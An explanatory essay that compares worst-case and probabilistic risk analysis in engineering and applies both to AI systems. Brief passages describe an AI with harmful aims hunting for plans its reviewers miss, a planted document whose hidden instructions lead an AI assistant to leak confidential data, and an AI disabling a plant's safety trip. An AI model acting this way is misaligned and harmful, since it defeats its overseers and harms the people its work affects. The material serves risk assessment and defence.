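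Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing design for an unsinkable vessel. According to a risk analysis, the ship is so unlikely to sink that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life they could be expected to save. The same money would save many more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should put in the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be a disaster.

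If society is willing to spend $10 million to save a life, the lifeboats are worth buying only if the true chance of sinking is at least 100 times the analyst's figure. That is a large error, but the two curves for the steel part differed by a factor of more than 150, even though both fitted the ordinary data.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson objects to probabilities for a different reason. Analysts usually calculate them from the failure rates of parts, but in *Engineering a Safer World* she argues that complex systems often have accidents like the Mars Polar Lander's, in which no part fails. Analysts could not have predicted that crash from failure rates, even perfect ones.

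*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about AI. One of its cases is a model that American healthcare providers used to decide which patients needed extra care. Its developers trained it to predict the cost of treatment as a proxy for illness. Less money is spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias, and the model did not malfunction. Even a good benchmark score would not have shown what happened when a health system relied on the model.

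Failures that look independent also tend to happen together. When the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas in 1984, its vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts and refrigeration unit were all out of operation. If each of four safeguards is out of action one day in ten, and the outages are unrelated, all four will be out about one day in 10,000. If one management decision to save money on maintenance causes all the outages, the figure may be closer to one day in ten. Leveson thinks most analysts would have multiplied the probabilities and dismissed the combination as too unlikely to consider.

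Leveson's most telling case involves an Air Force system with two relief valves. The operator was supposed to open the second if the first stuck. When the first valve stuck, the panel lights showed it as open, because the circuit detected only that power had reached the valve. The operator therefore did not open the second valve, and the system exploded. Analysts had done an extensive risk assessment and correctly found that the two valves were unlikely to fail together, but they had not considered the wiring. Leveson adds that if they had spotted the mistake, it would have made more sense to fix it than to estimate its probability.

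A worst-case analyst might have found it by assuming that the first valve sticks and asking what the operator would see. But Leveson's argument also counts against some traditional worst-case rules. Analysts applying the single-failure rule also imagine a component that stops working, so a lander whose parts all work could satisfy the rule and still crash. Her argument better supports rules that start from a dangerous state of the whole system, as STPA does.

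### What the two decision rules recommend

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a company can buy a barrier for €10 million that is certain to prevent an accident costing €1,000 million. The table shows the company's losses in millions of euros. The last three columns give the expected loss for three probabilities of an accident over the life of the plant.

| Choice | Worst loss | Expected loss at 0.1% | Expected loss at 1% | Expected loss at 10% |
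|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the barrier | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Do without it | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

A company that minimises its worst loss compares 10 with 1,000 and buys the barrier, whatever the probability. A company that minimises its expected loss buys it only if the probability *p* is more than 1%, because only then is *p* × 1,000 > 10.

If the experts can say only that the probability lies between 0.1% and 10%, the barrier saves an expected €1 million to €100 million, and the second rule gives no answer. Taking the midpoint doesn't help much, because the decision then depends on which kind of average the company uses, and that choice has nothing to do with the plant. The ordinary midpoint is about 5%, which favours buying. But if the experts are thinking in powers of ten, as they often do with rare events, the midpoint is exactly 1%, and buying and not buying are equally good.

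Minimising the worst loss avoids this problem, but it ignores price almost completely. The company would pay €999 million for the barrier even if the chance of an accident were one in a billion. A milder rule, minimax regret, minimises how much worse off the company could be than if it had made the best choice in hindsight. If the barrier cost €10 million, the regret would be €10 million for buying one it didn't need and €990 million for lacking one it did, so the company would buy it. At €600 million, the regrets would be €600 million and €400 million, so it wouldn't. In practice, engineers avoid absurd purchases by designing only against accidents they consider credible.

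Hansson also questions why anyone should minimise expected loss. The usual reason is that doing so leads to the smallest total loss in the long run. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will die each year, because chance evens out over many accidents. Chance does not even out for a single rare event. Someone choosing between a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people and a 1 in 10 chance of killing one can't know which choice will lead to fewer deaths, although the first has the lower expected loss. Hansson accepts that a government can reasonably adopt the expected-loss rule for a large group of such decisions, such as all car safety rules. But some losses, such as a nuclear war, are too big for any number of other decisions to balance out.

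### Reasons for assuming the worst about AI

People who work on AI safety often assume that whatever can go wrong will. The forum post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes several reasons for making this assumption, which its author thinks people confuse with one another. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend.

One reason to design against the worst case is that the AI may be working against the people who check it. If ten clever people review the plans of an AI with harmful aims, the AI will probably find a harmful plan that all ten miss, even if such plans are rare, because it is searching for one. Suppose a system has a hundred equally likely ways to fail, and engineers have fixed 99 of them. This removes 99% of the risk from chance failures, but it may remove hardly any of the risk from an opponent who is looking for the one that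 is left. This reason has little to do with most ordinary engineering, where hazards such as wind and corrosion don't search for weaknesses, but it has always applied to locks and bank software.

The post contrasts this with a common worry about the training process, which is a claim about probability. Some researchers argue that most of the models this process could produce would have harmful aims. But the process doesn't select for harmful models, so if half of the models it might find were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about even. The right response to someone who doubts this worry is therefore to argue about the probability.

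Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though usually nobody is listening, because a method that is secure under that assumption will also be secure in easier conditions. The same reasoning applies to ordinary engineering, where an airliner that can climb on one engine can also climb on two.

Some researchers focus on bad scenarios because they think their work will matter most there. One post making this case assumes that the chance of success, *p*, follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as research advances. The benefit of a little more progress is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%, so the same progress helps about 25 times as much at 50%. A researcher who thinks AI will probably turn out well should therefore prepare for a world in which it is less likely to. This advice is about choosing research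 projects, and it is not much use to an engineer who has to make one particular plant safe.

There may also be many unlikely dangers. The post's example is a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and corrupts it. The author doesn't expect this to happen, but guesses that about a hundred other scenarios are just as plausible. If each independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be nearly 10%. Engineers have the same reason to work through a long list of unlikely faults. The post's last reason, that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans, also applies to engineers.

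Mary Phuong suggested separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to work on the possibility that they will. An engineer can design for the worst case without expecting it, so sceptics who answer a worst-case rule with "that probably won't happen" are often disputing something the rule's author never claimed.

### If anything is possible, what can be left out?

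Hansson worries that it is too easy to argue from bare possibilities. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2004), an essay about nanotechnology, he examines "mere possibility arguments", arguments that nobody should take an action because it could lead to something terrible. Some of them are sound. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, the possibility that it is loaded is reason enough to stop, even with no evidence that it is. But someone could make the same kind of argument against almost any action, and against doing nothing, because either could start a quarrel that eventually leads to a war.

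Hansson proposes two tests. In the test of alternative effects, the analyst looks for an opposite result that is at least as plausible and important. Brain implants might let someone control another person's behaviour, but they might also let disabled people move again, so the first possibility can't settle the question by itself. In the test of alternative causes, the analyst asks whether the bad result is just as plausible without the action. Critics feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor. Hansson replies that any useful new technology might do that, including whatever researchers would work on instead.

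The airliner rule clearly passes both tests. An aircraft that can't climb after losing an engine offers no benefit comparable to the lives at stake, and the danger comes specifically from taking off in it. The fear that an AI design tool will make engineers forget how to do their own calculations is vaguer, and it less clearly passes the test of alternative causes, because ordinary design software might have the same effect. An analyst would have to explain what is different about AI.

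A critic could say that "at least as plausible" reintroduces probability. Hansson anticipates this objection and says the tests don't require a ranking, because an argument from possibility also loses its force when nobody can tell which of two outcomes is more plausible. That seems right when the fears are equally vague, but when one is slightly better supported, people using the tests will probably end up arguing about likelihood. Hansson calls the tests only a first beginning.

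### Costs, distractions and new dangers

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against excessive caution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that people who picture a terrible outcome pay too little attention to how likely it is, and that precautions carry their own risks. A principle that forbids anything that might cause serious harm therefore also forbids the precautions, so it gives no guidance.

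Cost is the most straightforward part of the problem, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is trying to reduce it. Its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) proposes to decide which accidents belong in the design basis of future reactors partly by how often the event that starts them is likely to occur. Rarer events would go into a separate category with less demanding analysis, which the agency says would reduce "unnecessary conservatism", and some would be dropped. The agency expects the whole package to save $1.86 billion, though much of the package has nothing to do with choosing accidents. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported the 553-page proposal in early July. The proposal was apparently not yet final on 28 October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) described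 a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the same presidential order.

Defenders of worst-case design can reply that the new categories depend on frequencies that are hardest to know for new kinds of reactor. But the NRC fairly points out that the old list was written with large water-cooled reactors in mind, and that some of the accidents on it make little sense for other designs. The agency has not given up on worst cases either, since it would still make applicants analyse a substantial release of radioactive material under pessimistic assumptions.

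Kroll and colleagues agree with Leveson that accidents can happen without failures. But they strongly object to questions about disasters from hypothetical future AI, especially when these draw attention away from the harm that existing systems do. This can happen, because time and money are limited. But preventive rules also address everyday accidents. Leveson describes how American railway managers blamed careless workers for accidents in coupling carriages, which killed 16,000 people between 1888 and 1894. In 1893 Congress required automatic couplers, so that workers no longer had to step between the carriages. Three years later, the death rate had fallen by 35%, though the railways were still converting.

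Sunstein's point about new dangers is the hardest to answer, because safety equipment does cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium broke loose inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that the builders had installed the piece as an extra safety feature. On one experimental NASA aircraft, engineers added a second version of the control software in case the first failed. Every software problem they found in flight testing came from the system that managed the two versions.

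Sometimes two worst cases require opposite designs. Train doors must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform, so that passengers don't fall out. But an engineer who considered only falls could leave passengers trapped in a fire, so the doors must also open anywhere in an emergency.

Dulac and colleagues reply that these examples mostly count against adding equipment, which they consider one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safer. Replacing a dangerous material or simplifying a design often costs less and leaves fewer parts to go wrong. This fits Hansson's preference for inherently safe design but is in some tension with his enthusiasm for multiple barriers. Both sides accept lifeboats, which are useful whatever sinks the ship. For most other barriers, engineers have to treat the barrier as part of the system and consider the worst it could do. Sunstein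 still defended a narrower form of worst-case thinking for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators also count the costs and dangers of the precautions.

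## The case for estimating probabilities

Sunstein's proviso is hard to meet without some idea of how likely accidents are, because a regulator weighing a precaution against its costs and dangers has to ask how often it will prevent one. Supporters of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) add that the money and attention a company spends on one safeguard are unavailable for others.

Suppose the safety team at the invented chemical plant has listed forty ways someone could die there and can deal with only six of them this year. Severity doesn't help the team choose, because every accident on the list is fatal. If one accident would happen about once in 50 years and another about once in a million years, preventing the first would save about 20,000 times as many lives on average. Without estimates of probability, the team will probably start with the accidents that are easiest to picture.

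The probability judgements hidden in a worst-case analysis are also hard to challenge. If an engineer estimates the chance of a falling aircraft at "less than 1 in 10 million a year", colleagues can check the figure against flight paths and crash records and object to it, but they have nothing to check if the engineer silently leaves the aircraft out.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that numerical predictions about AI are easier to check than vague ones. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is almost impossible to disprove, but anyone can compare a predicted tenfold rise in damage with what happens. To test whether a reviewer would catch bad numbers, the researchers sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to check, after falsifying three of them and the reasons behind them. The expert disputed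 all three. The test involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of records, so the result may not apply to rarer kinds of harm.

Numbers also let a regulator set a limit. Murray and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

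### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

An analyst starts by estimating how often each *initiating event* happens. These events are disturbances that the safeguards have to deal with. At the chemical plant, one such event is a dangerous command from the AI to cut off the cooling water while the feed is running. Assume the company hasn't yet fitted the metal stops that would keep some water flowing, and that the AI gives this command 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. Like the plant, these figures are invented.

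The analyst then draws an *event tree*, which branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. Here the temperature trip acts first and the relief valve second, so the tree has three endings. In this example, each safeguard fails 1 time in 100, independently of the other.

| After the dangerous command | Calculation | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The trip closes the feed | 0.1 × 0.99 | About once in 10 years |
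| The trip fails, but the relief valve opens | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | About once in 1,000 years |
| Both fail, and the contents decompose | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | Once in 100,000 years |

To find out why the trip fails 1 time in 100, the analyst works backwards with a *fault tree*. The failure goes at the top, with its possible causes underneath, joined by "gates". Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough to produce the failure. The trip fails if its thermometer sticks (4 times in 1,000), its circuit fails (1 in 1,000) or the feed valve jams (5 in 1,000). Because these probabilities are small, the analyst can add them, which gives 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100. The exact formula for two unrelated causes, P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), also subtracts the chance that both occur, but that makes little difference here.

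Under an AND gate, every cause has to occur, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If the trip had two thermometers and either could set it off, both would have to stick for the trip to miss the heat. If they stuck independently, the chance of that would be 16 in a million instead of 4 in 1,000.

Combining the trees gives the *minimal cut sets*. Each is a set of failures that together cause the accident but would not if any one were missing. Suppose the relief valve can fail because its inlet is blocked (6 times in 1,000) or because it sticks shut (4 in 1,000). Six minimal cut sets then begin with a dangerous command, because any of the three trip faults can coincide with either relief valve fault. The most frequent combines the command with a jammed feed valve and a blocked inlet. Its frequency is 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.006 a year, or three times in a million years. That is 30% of the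 total, so an inspector with limited time should check the feed valve and the relief valve's inlet first.

Finally, the analyst adds up the accident frequencies from all the initiating events. If the coolant pump also seizes once in 20 years, and the same two safeguards apply, that adds one accident in 200,000 years. The total rises to about one in 67,000 years. A full study would also estimate the damage from each sequence, which gives the kind of risk curve that Kaplan and Garrick preferred to a single number.

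### What shared failures do to the numbers

One accident from dangerous commands in 100,000 years sounds comfortable, but the figure assumes that the trip and the relief valve fail independently. The feed valve and the relief valve handle the same solvent, and a sticky residue could jam both. Suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables the other one too. The chance that both fail from a shared cause is then 0.001, and each has a 0.009 chance of failing by itself:

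0.1 × (0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.000108 a year

That is one accident in about 9,300 years, almost eleven times as often as before. When the trip fails, the relief valve also fails about 11% of the time, compared with 1% if the failures were unrelated.

Now suppose that the AI can change the trip's settings, and that whatever makes it cut off the water also makes it disable the trip. A corrupted software update might do both. Only the relief valve is left, so the accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 per year, or one accident in 1,000 years. The trip could still pass its annual test, because its thermometer, circuit and valve still work.

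This shows how much the plant gains from its rule that the AI shall have no write access to the trip. Without the rule, if the AI disabled the trip with every dangerous command, accidents would be about nine times as frequent as in the plant with shared failures, and 100 times as frequent as in the plant without them. If the AI disabled the trip in 1 of every 100 dangerous commands, and the safeguards were otherwise independent, the trip's chance of failing would rise from 1% to about 2%, and accidents would be about twice as frequent. To justify giving the AI write access, the company would have to show that the AI almost never makes both mistakes together, which is hard for a system whose internal workings are opaque.

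An engineer using worst-case analysis would write the same rule without this arithmetic. The arithmetic is more useful when the company has to decide what to do next. The table starts from the plant with shared failures and makes one change at a time.

| Change | One accident in |
|---|---|
| None | 9,300 years |
| Give the AI write access, so that every dangerous command disables the trip | 1,000 years |
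| Make the trip's separate failures ten times rarer | 9,900 years |
| Halve the number of dangerous commands | 18,500 years |
| Remove the shared causes | 123,000 years |

A much better trip hardly helps, because more than nine-tenths of the accidents come from shared causes. A manager without these figures might well buy one, because it would look sensible on a list of precautions.

The estimated accident rate depends heavily on a guess that a tenth of the failures are shared, but the ranking of the options is less sensitive to it. Even if the true share were a fiftieth, shared causes would account for about two-thirds of the accidents, and removing them would still be the best of the listed options.

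### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The best-known early use of these methods was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also called WASH-1400, which MIT professor Norman Rasmussen led for the NRC. The study used event trees and fault trees to work out how serious accidents might unfold at the large water-cooled reactors of the time. It estimated that a given reactor's core had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting each year. It also estimated that an individual American's yearly chance of being killed by an accident at any of 100 plants was less than 1 in 5 billion, far below the chance of being killed by lightning.

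Critics attacked both the figures and the way the summary presented them. A panel of the American Physical Society objected that the death estimates neglected longer-term exposure to radioactive material such as caesium. In 1978 a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis supported the basic method but found that the team had greatly understated the uncertainties. The NRC accepted many of the criticisms and withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

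Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open and was leaking cooling water. The leak led to the meltdown because the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

Rasmussen's team had warned about this kind of accident. It had found that a plant was more likely to lose its coolant through a small break than a large one, and that analysts needed to allow for operators responding badly. Engineers had worked hard to ensure that plants could survive the design-basis break of the largest pipe, but smaller leaks were the greater danger because they were also harder for operators to recognise.

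A single accident couldn't confirm the figure of 1 in 20,000, but it did support the team's approach, since asking how likely each accident was had drawn attention to one that a search for the biggest break could easily miss. The accident also gives Leveson's supporters some evidence. The light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, which is much the same flaw as in the Air Force system that exploded. Analysts could have found that flaw by asking what the operators would see, without estimating any probabilities.

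The NRC changed its mind about PRA after the accident. In the 1990s every American nuclear plant submitted one.

### Adapting the method to AI systems

A fault tree for an AI model is difficult to draw because the model has no parts with known failure rates, such as a thermometer or feed valve. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They start from a system's "aspects" instead of its parts. These include its capabilities (such as planning), its knowledge of particular fields (such as biochemistry) and its "affordances" (such as unrestricted internet access). Another category covers the people, institutions and ecosystems that the system could harm.

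Assessors take each aspect in turn, imagine it at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, hold the others constant, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm from the AI's competence as well as from its mistakes. An AI that is good at combining knowledge from different fields might invent an effective new scam, while one that misunderstands cause and effect might make disastrous decisions at a nuclear plant.

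They also look for dangerous combinations. An AI with strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network might plan an attack that would be impossible if it lacked any one of these. The combination works like a minimal cut set, because removing any one element prevents the harm.

For each hazard, assessors trace a *risk pathway*, the chain of steps from an aspect of the system to the harm. In one of Wisakanto and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant can add outside documents to the files it consults. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions. The assistant retrieves it while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to someone who shouldn't have it. Assessors can trace the pathway forwards, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. They can also consider how the harm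 might spread: if many hospitals adopt similar diagnostic software, for example, the same group of patients may get worse care at all of them.

Assessors then rate the severity of the harm on a six-level scale, which covers deaths, money, jobs, the environment and social disruption. Severity rises quickly from one level to the next, as the thresholds for deaths show.

| Severity level | Minimum deaths | Example |
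|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war |

The likelihood scale has nine bands, because a precise figure would suggest knowledge that nobody has. Most bands cover a factor of ten. The highest runs from certainty down to 1 in 10, and the second lowest runs from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million. The lowest is for events with a chance of 1 in a trillion or less, such as building a perpetual motion machine. No band covers estimates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.

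To choose a band, assessors estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. A simple version for misuse is:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can write a certain kind of malicious software. If it can, there is a 4% chance that somebody misuses this ability within a year, and if somebody does, there is a 10% chance of severe harm. The combined probability is 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500, which falls in the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Estimating each step avoids the mistake of treating the reactor's safeguards as independent, provided that the assessors take the earlier steps into account. Test results can inform individual steps. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, that is partial evidence of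 how often an attacker would.

A standard table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. The malicious software in this example scores 5. A globally catastrophic event with a 1 in 50 million chance scores 6, so the method avoids the problem with FMEA scores, which can rank a catastrophe below a nuisance. This order matches the expected number of deaths, which is at least 10 (500 million ÷ 50 million) for the catastrophe and at least 1.4 (700 ÷ 500) for the software.

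The results go into a report card that shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects, so that averaging can't hide a serious scenario. If assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, they use the highest estimate that someone can justify. This protects against complacency, but it also ranks the scenarios that people disagree about most higher. That is a drawback because the method's main attraction is that it shows which dangers deserve attention first.

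Wisakanto and colleagues work at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, which offers the method as a spreadsheet. It was still in early user testing when they described it, so it was too soon to know whether different teams would give the same AI similar scores.

### Putting numbers on AI-assisted cybercrime

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has estimated one kind of harm in much more detail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI could add to the economic damage from cyberattacks. AI companies usually add safeguards when a model's capabilities pass some threshold. The researchers object that nobody can tell how much these safeguards reduce the risk.

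They first combined types of attacker, target and attack, then kept nine scenarios that were realistic and likely to change with AI, favouring kinds of attack that had been common. The scenarios range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to a leading state's hackers stealing missile designs. In each, the expected yearly damage is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

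The researchers first estimated the damage without AI. In their most detailed example, criminal gangs attack companies with yearly revenues of $10 million to $50 million. The gangs steal a company's data, lock its files and demand a ransom. To estimate the number of gangs, the researchers started with about 700 groups and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of about ten people. They then kept the 40% that go after companies of this size, the 40% of those that both steal and lock data, and the 29% of those that break in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten gangs:

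10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4% chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each stage of an attack. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. They combine like causes under an AND gate, since an attack fails if the gang gets into the network but can't take control of it.

As a rough check, the researchers worked out from their figures that the gangs would earn about $20 million a year in ransoms. If everyone else in the business earned a similar amount per person, the worldwide total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024.

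There were no records from which to calculate the effect of AI, so the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, nine of whom agreed to take part. These experts looked at tasks from two tests of AI hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. For each task, they assumed that criminals had an AI that could do it and everything easier, and estimated how each factor would change. They gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. With ten factors and five tasks for each, every expert had 50 estimates to make. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and made a second round of estimates.

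This took so much time that the nine experts covered only the scenario with the smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human specialist checked its estimates for implausible values.

The researchers put the estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. The arrows start at the AI's test scores and lead to factors such as the number of gangs and the chance of success at each stage. A computer simulates the result many times. In each run it picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to get a figure for yearly damage. Together, the runs show how widely the possible damage varies. Using one expert per run matters because someone who expects a large rise in one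 factor may well expect large rises in others, and mixing experts would hide that.

Expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine modelled scenarios. The amateur invoice fraud had the largest relative increase, partly because AI was already good at writing personalised emails. Expected damage was significantly higher still with a hypothetical AI that could do all the researchers' test tasks. The reasons varied by scenario, with AI sometimes increasing the number of attacks and sometimes making them more successful or more harmful.

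In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of the time would hinder skilled hackers more than it helped them. The researchers also traced part of the fall to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the original estimates. Suppose an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 5% chance of costing $100 million, so that its average cost is about $6 million. An estimator who leaves out the rare case will put the average near $1 million, even if AI has changed nothing. The apparent fall is therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

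The human and simulated experts can be compared only for ransomware against smaller companies. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. If the same is true of the other eight scenarios, their results are probably too low.

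The uncertainty is also very large. For the smaller companies, the simulated experts' estimates put the yearly damage with the AI of October 2025 between about $9 million and $1.7 billion, leaving out the lowest and highest 5% of simulations. The results assume that criminals can use all of the AI's capabilities despite its safeguards, and that defenders don't improve in response. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions, but think the models can help people compare risks and set priorities.

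They also hope that publishing the numbers will help experts find exactly where they disagree, and the workshop gives some support for this. Some experts expected AI to bring new gangs into the ransomware business. Others replied that technical skill was not the main obstacle, because an established group has to accept newcomers, and one such group, LockBit, had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. They disagreed about one factor, the number of gangs, and investigators could help settle this by counting new gangs.

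## The case for combining the two

Murray and colleagues could only narrow their estimate of the yearly damage from one kind of AI-assisted ransomware to between about $9 million and $1.7 billion. A company can still use such a range to rank its defences, but few people would accept it as grounds for allowing something that might kill thousands. Engineers in several dangerous industries combine both methods by requiring a design to survive a short list of the most serious accidents, regardless of how likely they are, and estimating probabilities for the rest.

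Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to do the same. Developers would estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from their models, independent experts would audit the estimates, and a regulator would compare them with limits set in advance. For the most severe harms, developers would have to supply deterministic proof of safety, not just an estimate.

### Five industries that use both

Their main argument is precedent. They looked at five industries and concluded that each one mixes fixed requirements with estimates.

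| Industry | What the system must survive | What analysts estimate | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A set list of severe accidents, such as a break in a main coolant pipe | How often the core would melt, whether the containment would fail, and the harm outside the plant | National regulators, following international standards |
| Aviation | Losing an engine at the worst point of take-off | The likelihood and severity of many other hazards | National authorities, following international standards |
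| Cybersecurity | No agreed list | Expected losses in money | No single authority, though insurers press for estimates |
| Finance | A severe recession or market crash | Losses from investments, fraud and internal failures | Banking supervisors, such as the US Federal Reserve |
| US Navy submarines | Flooding | Hazards of new technology, such as battery fires | The Navy, which keeps design, materials and testing under separate control |

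Banks rely mostly on estimates. If a bank's "value at risk" for one day is $1 million at the 95% level, it expects to lose no more than that on 95% of days. The figure doesn't show how much it could lose on the other 5%, roughly one trading day a month, so analysts also calculate the average loss on those days. Supervisors then add a stress test, in which the bank must show that it could survive a slump they specify.

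The submarine programme, SUBSAFE, is at the other extreme. The Navy certifies a boat only on facts that someone can verify by measurement or test, which rules out probability estimates. Engineers do use estimates for technologies such as lithium-ion batteries, which are too new to have a track record.

Cybersecurity fits the pattern badly. Touzet and colleagues count a popular scoring system for software flaws as "deterministic-style" because it rates how severe a flaw is and largely ignores how likely anyone is to exploit it. But a severity score doesn't show that a system would withstand any particular attack. This weakens the precedent, because cybersecurity is probably the closest of the five industries to AI. Attackers adapt to each new defence, old data soon go out of date, and many companies keep their breaches secret. The comparison also can't show that combining the methods made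 the other industries safe.

### How the parts fit together

The invented chemical plant shows what each part contributes. The fixed accident is a complete loss of cooling while the feed is open and the temperature trip is out of action, and the relief valve must be big enough to handle it. This requirement is a minimum, so the company can't install a smaller valve even if it shows that the accident would happen only once in 1,000 years.

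The probabilistic assessment then reveals a weakness that the floor does not cover. The requirement is based on the assumption that the relief valve opens, but most of the estimated accidents came from shared causes that disabled the trip and the relief valve together.

Both analyses could still be wrong, for example because nobody considered that a supplier might send the wrong solvent. Defence in depth covers such mistakes. A blast wall between the vessel and the control room protects the operators whatever makes the vessel burst.

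The company also needs to know when it can stop spending. British law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), applies a test that the Court of Appeal set out in 1949, as HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and can refuse a measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

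Suppose an explosion at the plant would cost €200 million, including the value the government places on lives. Removing the shared causes would cut explosions from one in 9,300 years to one in 123,000. Over the plant's remaining 30 years, that lowers the expected loss from about €645,000 to €49,000, a saving of roughly €600,000. A company that minimises expected loss would pay up to €600,000 for the change. Under ALARP, it would probably have to make the change even if it cost €1 million, since that is less than twice the benefit, but it could refuse if the change cost €60 million.

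The test favours safety but still considers cost, which the rule of minimising the worst loss ignores. It doesn't set a ratio of cost to safety benefit, and HSE notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors make a cost grossly disproportionate. The ratio should rise with the risk, so a company has to accept worse value for money when it is protecting people from a major accident.

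Some safety engineers think probabilistic risk calculations are misleading. In *How I Became a Better Safety Engineer*, Miller (2022) describes an explosion at a plant whose risks his team had modelled in detail. It destroyed a water treatment building outside the area the model marked as dangerous. The building was supposed to hold only water and some biological treatment, but a fault upstream let flammable liquid into the water, and a heater ignited the vapour. Miller calls the hazard "entirely predictable" and blames the model for drawing attention to the places with the most equipment. He concludes that numerical estimates can't show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable. His case at least shows that a plant shouldn't rely on a probabilistic assessment alone to find hazards that the baseline safety rules missed. A HAZOP team working through the pipes might have asked what else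 could flow into the water system.

### What "risk-informed" means

Combining the methods raises the question of which should prevail when they disagree. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives its answer in the *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999), which was still on the NRC's *Risk Assessment* guidance list in 2026. The NRC favours a "risk-informed" approach, in which officials consider the numbers from a risk assessment together with other factors, such as safety margins, defence in depth and the plant's record. It does not endorse a "risk-based" approach, in which officials decide solely on the numbers, because the assessments are too uncertain and may be incomplete.

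Suppose a nuclear plant's owner wants to remove a backup pump and calculates that doing so would hardly change the risk of a meltdown. A risk-based regulator would agree if the total risk stayed under the limit. A risk-informed regulator would also ask what would protect the core if the calculation were wrong, and might insist on keeping the pump. The NRC expects to use risk assessments to tighten some rules as well as relax others, since an assessment can reveal dangers that the traditional analysis underestimated.

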